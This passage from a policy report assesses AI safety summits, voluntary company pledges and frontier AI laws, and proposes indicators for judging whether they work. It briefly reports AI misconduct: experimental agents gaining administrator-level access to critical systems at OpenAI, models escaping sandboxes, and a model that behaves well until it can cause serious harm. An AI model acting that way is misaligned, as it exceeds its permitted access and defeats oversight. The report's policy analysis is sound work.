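| Text | Signatories | Most definite promise | Deadline | Measure | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Support an international network of safety research | None, except to meet again in 2024 | None | Prominent |
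| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Develop shared thresholds for severe risk | Paris summit, February 2025 | The thresholds, once agreed | Prominent |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | Each company's own limits | Main subject |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries | Strengthen AI transparency | None on safety | None on safety | Almost absent |
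| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and at least nine companies | Build ways to shut models down | None | A common framework, not yet written | Prominent |

Britain called the first meeting, at Bletchley Park, the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Both the United States and China signed it, but its wording is mild. Countries "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans.

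Freshfields, a law firm, reports that ministers at Seoul aimed to agree before the next summit on when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk, such as by helping someone acquire a biological weapon or by evading human oversight. China did not sign this statement. Outsiders can check whether the commitment was met because it specified a topic and a deadline. Two and a half years later, the Paris Call still contained no shared risk limits.

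France renamed its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and moved its focus away from safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, while organisations had to hold their presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, signed the final statement. Ali Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, noted that the statement contained nothing concrete on AI safety and did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

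Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain found the text too vague on global governance and lacking on national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back. Counting signatures would miss this difference, and would rank the Paris statement far above the other summit statements because it had the most signatories.

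### What the Paris Call asks of its signatories

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted another meeting in Paris, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and describes the list as still open. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the company Sakana AI.

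The wording also differs. The Dutch text and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not. If this were a treaty, lawyers would have to settle which version each party had accepted.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked teeth.

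Developers made one fairly definite promise, which was to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. SB 1047 would have legally required something similar, but SB 53 left that requirement out. An auditor could ask a company to demonstrate a shutdown, but under the Call, no one is responsible for doing so.

Other promises are easier to avoid. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices", so a company that now allows little outside testing could argue that it already complies. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in a country without such standards.

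The Call's passage on incidents covers more than SB 53 does. It refers to serious cyber and AI control incidents and other early signs of serious harm, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face would fit that description, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the Call. However, signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. OpenAI could have kept the July attack secret without violating this passage.

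### How companies scored on their White House commitments

The most detailed evidence on whether companies keep voluntary commitments concerns an earlier set of eight, which the Biden White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

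The companies averaged about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before scoring ended. They think the commitments suited the first group's business better than the second's. Scores vary even more by commitment.

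| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

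The paper reports two averages for the security of model weights because its text gives Palantir, a data analysis company, a zero, while its table gives Palantir full marks. This commitment ranks last on both averages, and it is one of the most relevant to catastrophic risk because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the commitments listed.

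The highest average, for the commitment to mark audio and images, is misleading because many companies got full marks for not making models that produce either. Without that commitment's four indicators, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%. Companies that largely don't develop models could also score zero for not describing how they protect model weights, so companies can gain or lose points on commitments that hardly apply to them.

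A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence of compliance. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so the low security score may understate what they do. Vague wording such as "protect children" also made scoring harder, and the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the 480 scores.

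Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a commitment had changed a company's behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to advertise, so that promise resembles a shallow treaty. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, and in particular on whether it led them to do anything differently.

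### The Seoul commitments after the deadline

The commitments companies made in Seoul were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker covered the 16 original signatories. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, states that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component of their commitments. This is a strict test, because a company that missed one component fails just like one that did nothing. But the companies signed voluntarily and had nine months to write a document whose contents they largely controlled.

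The closest evidence for 2026 is a broader set of grades in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation. The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral ranked last, four months before it signed the Paris Call. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The grades depend on reviewers' judgement and on what companies disclose. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition.

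Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development and had gradually abandoned their bans on military uses. A company can keep a voluntary promise for years and drop it when it becomes expensive, which may be when the promise matters most.

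### Evidence from treaties

Treaties are legally binding, so one might expect them to change behaviour more than declarations do. In 2022, a team led by Steven Hoffman published in *PNAS* the largest synthesis so far of evidence on how well treaties work. In a ten-year project, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. These studies covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

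The studies measured everything from trade flows to torture, so the team converted each result to a common scale:

z-statistic = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

The team then combined the results and looked for patterns by policy area and treaty design. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. One of the largest benefits in the data was a fall in child labour associated with a trade agreement, while studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase.

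In treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency had no such association. Voluntary AI commitments rely mostly on transparency. Public reports would make broken promises easier to find, but the treaty evidence gives little reason to expect that exposure alone will stop companies from breaking them.

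One weakness of the synthesis is that a z-statistic reflects the size of a study as well as the size of an effect, so a study with four times as many observations can produce the same z-statistic from half the effect. The method is therefore better at detecting whether treaties have effects than at measuring them. Poirier and Hoffman also concede that researchers may not have studied some treaties rigorously enough to find a benefit. However, the team planned its main comparisons, of policy areas and enforcement mechanisms, before seeing the results, and included them in its protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*.

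Selection, the problem Downs and colleagues raised about compliance rates, is harder to deal with. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein, accepted that selection can bias estimates of treaties' effects but argued that a treaty can both attract states already willing to comply and constrain them. Selection also affects the result on enforcement. If states accept penalties mainly in agreements they expect to keep, adding a penalty to an unpopular agreement will help less than the synthesis suggests.

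Non-binding texts have been studied less, but one case is discouraging. After the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, researchers asked informed people in four rich countries about its effects, first at 11 months and again at four years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that both times, most of them said the code had not directly led to any significant change in policy or regulation.

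In the treaty synthesis, studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duty does. If so, a declaration could achieve some of what a treaty does. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change their policies, in which case the measured effect would come from that decision rather than from signing.

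Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties achieve less when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because reaching consensus weakens the text. The 2025 Paris statement fits this pattern because it had the most signatories and the least content on safety, but the French hosts' choice of theme may explain this just as well.

### Results that can be traced to a summit

Defenders of the summits argue that the texts matter less than what grew out of the meetings, such as safety institutes, scientific reports and contacts between governments. Of these, the International AI Safety Report is the most clearly linked to the summits. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley and resolved at Seoul to support further editions, according to the UK government. Without the summits, other surveys of the science would probably have appeared, but not one backed by so many governments. It is unclear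 whether the report changes officials' decisions, and its absence from the Paris statement isn't encouraging.

The network of safety institutes grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), in which leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together on AI safety science. The United States convened the network in November 2024. It still exists under its new name, and signatories of the Paris Call want it to make test results easier to compare.

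The link is weaker for the American institute. The United States announced it at Bletchley, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported, but President Biden had signed the executive order behind it a few days earlier. The summit may have hastened the announcement but probably didn't cause the decision. Similarly, OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the summit can at most have spread such frameworks to companies that had not yet adopted one.

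Contacts between governments are the hardest result to judge, because outsiders have little way of knowing whether private conversations have prevented misunderstandings or prepared later agreements. China joined the talks at Bletchley and signed in Paris in 2025, but did not join the Seoul statement on risk thresholds or the Paris Call. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul and has signed nothing at the Paris meetings, though Bessent's participation in November shows it still talks to the others.

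One promise from Bletchley looked broken at first but later came closer to being kept. Four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) pre-release access. An evaluation that ended then, six months after the summit, would have recorded a failure. By 2026, companies were listing vulnerabilities found by UK AISI in their system cards. The promise may have contributed to this change, but developers also wanted the institute's expertise.

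## What a law can change without being enforced

The probability chain described earlier counts only a law's benefits once it is in force and companies obey it. Campaigners can point to four other benefits of passing a law. Companies may prepare before the deadline, and other legislatures may copy the text. Journalists, employees and courts can use what the law makes companies publish, and a government can quickly enlarge a small agency after a shock. All four are plausible, but each could also have happened without the law.

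### Preparing before the deadline

A company that will have to follow a rule in two years has reason to start early, because redesigning products and retraining staff takes time. The British government, for example, announced a tax on sugary soft drinks in March 2016 and began collecting it in April 2018. By then, according to the Treasury, more than half of manufacturers had cut the sugar in their drinks. Scarborough and colleagues (2020) estimated in *PLOS Medicine* that by February 2019 the share of drinks above the tax's lower sugar threshold was about 34 percentage points smaller than it would have been without the tax.

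Researchers can measure the sugar in a drink, but the evidence on frontier AI is mostly companies' safety frameworks, which show what the companies promise to do.

| Change | Situation before | Sign that a law caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks (February 2026) | It tracked weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy | Its change log names the EU's code of practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
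| Microsoft promises first-stage tests for every model those rules cover (February 2026) | It set the scope itself | The same change log |
| Anthropic publishes a compliance framework (December 2025) | It had published a safety policy since 2023 | SB 53 required the document, but much of the content is older |
| xAI revises its framework (30 December 2025) | It had published one since February 2025 | Only the date, two days before SB 53 took effect |

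Microsoft is the best-documented case. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered three dangers, and the 2026 version added two. One of these, harmful manipulation, is covered by the EU's code but not by California's SB 53, according to METR's list of the risks in each set of rules. SB 53 therefore probably explains at most one of the additions. Microsoft was also preparing for RAISE almost a year before that law's duties start.

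The additions have little content so far. For the three older dangers, Microsoft describes four levels of risk and requires further review and safeguards at the top two. For the new dangers, it describes no levels yet and says only that it is researching how to test for them, so there is not yet a test that a model could fail.

Anthropic was already disclosing most of what is in its SB 53 framework. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), but it wrote that much of the document reflected practices it had followed for years. Legislators acknowledged in the act's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently.

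The improvement at xAI was brief. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that xAI's December revision strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. The next revision, in June 2026, weakened or removed 24 commitments. It replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a standard test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

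The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. None of these cases shows a company delaying a release because a law was coming. The best-known example of restraint, Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos only to vetted organisations, came from the company's own security concerns, and CSIS points out that no authority could have required the company to do this.

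A better test would compare the safety work companies did before and after a law became likely, and check whether companies outside its thresholds changed just as much. If they did, the law probably didn't cause the change.

### Laws as templates

Legislators copy existing laws because it saves drafting and companies find it harder to complain about duties they already have. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (October 2025) raised the possibility that other states would follow SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois version, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

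Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same computing and revenue thresholds and an almost identical definition of catastrophic risk. The main addition is an annual independent audit. Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

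Only five state senators voted against the Illinois bill, and the House passed it unanimously (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Lawmakers estimate that the three states with such rules make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country, so the rules can have effects well beyond those states.

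New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but the amended act adopted California's revenue and casualty thresholds and its concern with loss of control. Carnegie's guide is therefore only partly right that SB 53 inspired New York's framework, as it says SB 53 also did for Illinois. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", though the texts may also be similar because the same experts and companies worked on many of them.

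California's template had opposite effects in the two states. Illinois adopted the text and added audits, while New York dropped a ban on unreasonably risky releases that its legislature had already passed. Both states also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident.

Without SB 53, Illinois might have passed nothing, or it might have copied the stricter New York bill. The near-unanimous vote makes the first more likely, since a mild bill with a precedent is easy to support. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the technology lobby's opposition. When one state's law follows another's, the later law counts as a benefit of the earlier one only to the extent that it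 goes beyond what the second state would have passed anyway.

### Promises that outsiders can use

Once a company has published a promise, outsiders can compare it with what the company does, even if no official enforces it.

OpenAI's framework, for example, called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had crossed that threshold but lacked the safeguards. As Nolan reported, OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. This commitment led to a public argument, but it isn't known to have changed the model's safeguards.

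OpenAI's framework also predates SB 53, and officials have pressured the company in other ways. After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter dated 4 August in which a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites consumer protection and data privacy laws. Neither Iowa nor Pennsylvania has a law like SB 53. In October 2025, California's attorney general won safety concessions from OpenAI because the company needed his approval to restructure, according to the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025).

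SB 53 could make companies' commitments more stable. Anthropic wrote that under the law these commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", and Zhu's study allows a rough check. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and asked whether a reader of the company's own explanation would learn of each change. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. For the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the companies did not mention 30% of the changes and described another 34% only vaguely.

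Companies left 60% of changes unmentioned or vague before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, so there is no sign that quiet changes have become rarer. But eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person independently checked it. Some of the weakened commitments may also have been outdated or impractical.

Anthropic's documents show one way around SB 53. The company treats its compliance framework as the document the law requires and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary one. In 2026 it dropped a commitment in the voluntary policy to pause training under certain conditions. It announced this, but its account of the revision left out 27 of the 86 changes. The attorney general can enforce the compliance framework, so SB 53 gives less protection to promises a company makes elsewhere.

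### Enlarging a small agency after a shock

Building an agency takes time that a government may not have in a crisis. In 2006, Congress created BARDA, which funds medicines against pandemics and biological attacks. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Congress gave BARDA billions of dollars, and the agency could quickly sign contracts with vaccine makers it already worked with.

In 2024, Leicht expected the AI safety institutes' recommendations to be influential when the next political opportunity came, and suggested that campaigners should have focused more on funding and protecting the institutes during the first opportunity.

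An existing agency can take on new work quickly, though a government may still give the work to another agency. The response to the Mythos model is partial evidence of this. CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies within weeks of the model's restricted release, but its budget did not grow to match, and the job of deciding which models are dangerous went to the NSA.

A government can also start from nothing. Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. An existing agency may therefore save a determined, well-funded government months rather than years. Those months could matter a great deal when developers release new models several times a year. The best measure is the time between a shock and the first test result that officials can use.

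### When a weak law is worse than none

A weak law can also make a stronger one less likely. Suppose that a weak law cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.5%. If legislators don't pass it, there is a 30% chance that they will later pass a strong law that cuts the risk by 5%, so the expected cut from waiting is 1.5%. If they do pass the weak law, and any strong law would replace it, then:

expected cut = P(strong law follows) × 5% + P(no strong law follows) × 0.5%

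Passing the weak law is better than waiting as long as the chance of a strong one stays above about 22%. If that chance falls to 15%, the expected cut is only 1.2%. If the weak law makes a strong one easier to pass and the chance rises to 40%, the expected cut is 2.3%.

An early law can lower that chance by using up political attention. Leicht warned that early rules are unpopular because their costs come at once and their benefits come later, and that officials who hear dire warnings too early may not believe later ones. Events in California since July 2026 suggest otherwise so far. Even with SB 53 in place, legislators held a hearing on its gaps and Newsom's advisers proposed much stronger rules. The attack probably did the most to revive their interest, so the result might have been different in a year without one.

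A law can also lead a company to reduce its voluntary commitments to the legal minimum. In 2025 Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In the 2026 version, it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in the EU's code. Microsoft described the change in its change log as aligning with "regulatory obligations". Reviewing a document less often may do little harm, but a company could weaken a more important safeguard in the same way.

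State laws may also invite preemption, since companies can cite the differences between them to argue for a single federal rule. Illinois tried to guard against a weak federal rule by letting companies follow an equivalent federal standard in place of its law only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. This condition would not stop Congress from preempting the law altogether.

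False assurance may be the hardest of these harms to detect. An engineer who has heard that SB 53 protects whistleblowers might report a danger and only then learn that the late amendments Winshell criticised had excluded the engineer from its protection. The public could likewise rely too much on the Illinois audits. Scott Wisor of the campaign group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its own framework, pass the audit and still release something risky.

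### Symbolic laws and laws that build support

The political scientist Murray Edelman gave a classic account of this danger in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that a regulatory law often reassures a large, unorganised public, which then stops paying attention, while the regulated industry stays attentive and wins the arguments over how officials apply the law.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), based on a survey of 346 organisations, that employers responded to vague American civil rights laws by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination offices and written rules. These showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. In 2011 she and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had increasingly accepted such structures as evidence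 of fair treatment, which meant employers had helped to define compliance.

SB 53 carries the same risk, because it lets companies set their own standards. Zhu also found that companies left 70% of weakened commitments unmentioned or vague, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. That fits the theory that organisations display one thing and do another, though Zhu draws no conclusion about anyone's intentions.

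Research on policy feedback, the effect of existing policies on later politics, gives more reason for hope. Social Security, the American public pension, began as a modest programme that excluded many workers. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) describes how it gave retired people more income and a strong reason to take part in politics. They became one of the most active groups of voters and defended the programme when politicians proposed cuts. But in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argue that a policy can also weaken its own support when it imposes losses that people did not expect.

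An AI safety law doesn't pay anyone directly, and people who avoid a disaster don't know that they have benefited, so support would have to come from groups with a more direct stake, such as auditors, state officials and companies that have already paid to comply. OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence for this. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in April 2026 one of its representatives told Illinois senators that state laws could help to create a "de facto national direction of travel". The change came before the Hugging Face attack, so embarrassment over that can't explain it. OpenAI may have preferred similar state laws to conflicting ones, and its later request to strengthen SB 53 might also have served to burden competitors.

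The two theories make different predictions about what companies do internally. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Making a particular person or committee responsible for results led to the broadest increases in the diversity of managers, while training and performance evaluations did much less. An AI company's framework is therefore more likely to matter if it names someone who can stop a release. Microsoft's gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, but a record of them refusing a release would be much stronger evidence that the framework matters.

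If SB 53 is building support for further regulation, California is likely to add duties in 2027 that companies don't already meet, and auditors and some developers are likely to defend those duties against opponents. If the law is mainly symbolic, legislators will cite it as proof that they have acted, and companies will keep weakening their frameworks.

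## Which later indicators track real change

A funder needs later-stage indicators, which are measured after enactment, to tell whether a law is changing companies or only reassuring the public. These include an agency's headcount, fines and incident counts, but they differ widely in how much they reveal about risk. Four tests help to compare them.

- Closeness to the danger: how few uncertain steps separate the indicator from a lower risk of harm.
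- Sensitivity to the policy: how different the result would have been without the law.
- Difficulty of faking: how hard it is for a company or agency to get a good result without making the change that the indicator is supposed to reflect.
- Speed: how soon after enactment the first usable result arrives.

In a 2012 paper for the OECD, Coglianese argued that the best indicators almost always measure the problem a rule was meant to solve. Nobody can do this for a rare AI catastrophe, so evaluators also have to use less direct indicators.

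| Indicator | Closeness | Sensitivity | Difficulty of faking | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff in post | Low | High | Medium | Months |
| Rules in force | Low | High | High | Months to years |
| Information requests and audits | Medium | High | Medium | About a year |
| Penalties | Medium | High | High | Two years or more |
| Incident reports | Medium | High | Low | About a year |
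| Releases delayed or changed after outside testing | High | Medium | Medium | One to two years |
| Safeguards checked by outsiders | High | Medium | High, if outsiders choose the tests | One to two years |
| Rate of serious incidents | Very high | Low | Medium | Many years |

These ratings are rough judgements about laws for frontier developers. No indicator does well on every test, and the ones that give results soonest mostly measure the danger least directly.

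An indicator is informative if a working law and a failing law would produce different results. Suppose an evaluator gives a law an even chance of working and expects companies to publish safety frameworks with 95% probability if it works and 90% if it doesn't. Seeing the frameworks raises the evaluator's confidence from 50% to only 51%. Suppose also that the chance of a company delaying a release after an outside test is 30% in a given year if the law works and 5% if it doesn't. One such delay raises confidence from 50% to 86%, while a year without one lowers it only to 42%. Such delays are worth looking for even though one probably won't happen in any given year.

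### How each indicator can mislead

An agency can fall behind even as it hires, if its work grows faster than its staff. If 36 people evaluate 40 major releases a year, each release gets 0.9 of a person's working year. If the staff then grows by half while releases double, the time for each release falls by a quarter. Money and skill also don't guarantee influence, as CAISI's small part in the decisions of June 2026 showed. The share of major models that the agency tested before release is a more useful indicator than its headcount or budget.

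Rules can take effect before anyone knows how to follow them. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems would have taken effect in August 2026 with no listed standard if legislators had not postponed them. An evaluator should therefore check that the supporting standards and forms exist, as well as when the rules take effect.

The number of information requests and audits measures effort, and a careless audit counts as much as a careful one. New York City's enforcement department, for example, missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found at the same companies. The number of requests can also rise because companies keep giving incomplete answers. The share of requests that companies answer in full and on time is a better measure.

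Officials issue few penalties when companies comply, but also when officials don't look for violations. For example, they would issue two penalties whether companies committed 20 violations and officials detected and punished 10% of them, or companies committed two and officials punished both. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know how many companies officials inspected and how they chose them. Random inspections are best, because inspections that follow complaints overstate how often a typical company breaks the rules.

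The total value of fines is an even worse guide than their number, because legislators can reduce or remove the fine for the same conduct. According to the September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

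A delayed release is stronger evidence, but companies delay products for many reasons. A company could announce an unrealistic date and later present the delay as caution. The evidence is strongest when an outsider reports a flaw, the company changes the model or its safeguards, and the outsider tests it again. Even then, a law may not have caused the fix, since companies have fixed vulnerabilities that UK AISI found even though no law required it.

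Checks on safeguards are reliable only if the outsiders running them have enough access and independence. A company can train a model to resist the attacks in a known test without making it much safer against new ones. It can also stop hiring testers who embarrass it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act doesn't protect model evaluation organisations from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations. Outsiders should therefore choose some of the tests themselves and be free to publish a bad result.

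### When reported incidents double and true incidents fall

The number of incident reports depends on how many incidents happen and how many of them companies notice and report:

reported incidents = true incidents × share that companies notice and report

In this invented example, a reporting law takes effect at the start of year 1, and companies use AI agents more every year.

| | Year before the law | Year 1 | Year 2 |
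|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Share noticed and reported | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Hours of agent use | 10 million | 20 million | 30 million |
| Reported incidents per million hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| True incidents per million hours | 10 | 4 | 2 |

In year 1, reported incidents double although true incidents fall by 20%. Dividing by use helps only a little, because the reported rate stays at 2 while the true rate falls by 60%. In year 2, the share of incidents that companies report stays the same, so the fall in reports from 40 to 30 matches the 25% fall in true incidents. A reporting law's first year is therefore a poor baseline for its second unless that share has stopped changing.

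The public can face more danger even when the number of incidents per hour of use falls. If use triples and that rate halves, total incidents rise by half. An evaluator should publish both figures, since the rate is better for judging how carefully companies work and the total is better for judging how much harm people face.

Companies can't report what they haven't noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, experimental agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The public may never hear of an attack that has no outside victim.

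A second, independent source can help estimate how many incidents are missing. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, then catch a second group and count how many are already marked. In year 1 of the example, suppose companies report 40 incidents and outside investigators find 20, of which 10 are also in the companies' reports. The companies have reported half of the investigators' cases, which suggests that their 40 reports are half of all incidents and that the true total is about 80. The estimate will be too low if the most visible incidents are more likely to appear in both lists, as they probably are.

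None of this produces a usable rate for catastrophes. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1% without an effective law and 0.5% with one, the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the law and 95% with it. Someone who was 50% confident that the law was effective would be only about 51% confident after ten years without a catastrophe. Five years without one can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an annual chance as high as 45%.

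Evaluators therefore have to count smaller incidents and hope they share causes with the large ones, but some don't. For example, better sandboxes might stop most clumsy escapes but do nothing about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cause serious harm.

Comparing the years before and after a law can also mislead because AI models keep changing. Carnegie's guide to SB 53 predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. If incidents would have risen from 100 to 200 a year without the law, a rise to 130 is a success. The 200 is hard to estimate, and the best comparison would be a group of similar companies that the law doesn't cover, if one exists.

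### What happened when air traffic controllers reported more errors

Aviation regulators have faced these problems for decades. In American air traffic control, an operational error occurs when a controller's actions let aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. Reported errors rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attributed most of the increase to better reporting. Controllers could now report their own mistakes confidentially without punishment, and new software detected errors at facilities near airports.

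In *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General doubted that better reporting alone explained the increase in recorded errors. The centres that control high-altitude flights had used automatic detection for years, so their error counts should have stayed about the same if only reporting had improved. They rose by 39%, from 353 to 489, so at least part of the increase was probably real.

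Another 147 of the 653 extra errors, or 23% of the national increase, came from reclassifying landings in Southern California. Controllers there had permission to let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than normal. Safety officials withdrew the permission and then counted landings made under it as errors, although the landings were no more dangerous than before.

By a rough calculation, true errors account for 136 of the 653 extra errors (21%) if they rose only at the high-altitude centres, and about 475 (73%) if they rose by 39% at every facility. Even the lower figure could be too high, because controllers everywhere faced stricter checks on whether pilots had repeated their instructions correctly.

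The most severe errors rose from 37 to 43 and then to 55 in 2011. Serious errors are harder to overlook, so these figures also suggest a real increase, but the change from 37 to 43 could easily be chance. AI regulators will also have difficulty telling real changes from chance if they have only a handful of serious incidents to compare each year.

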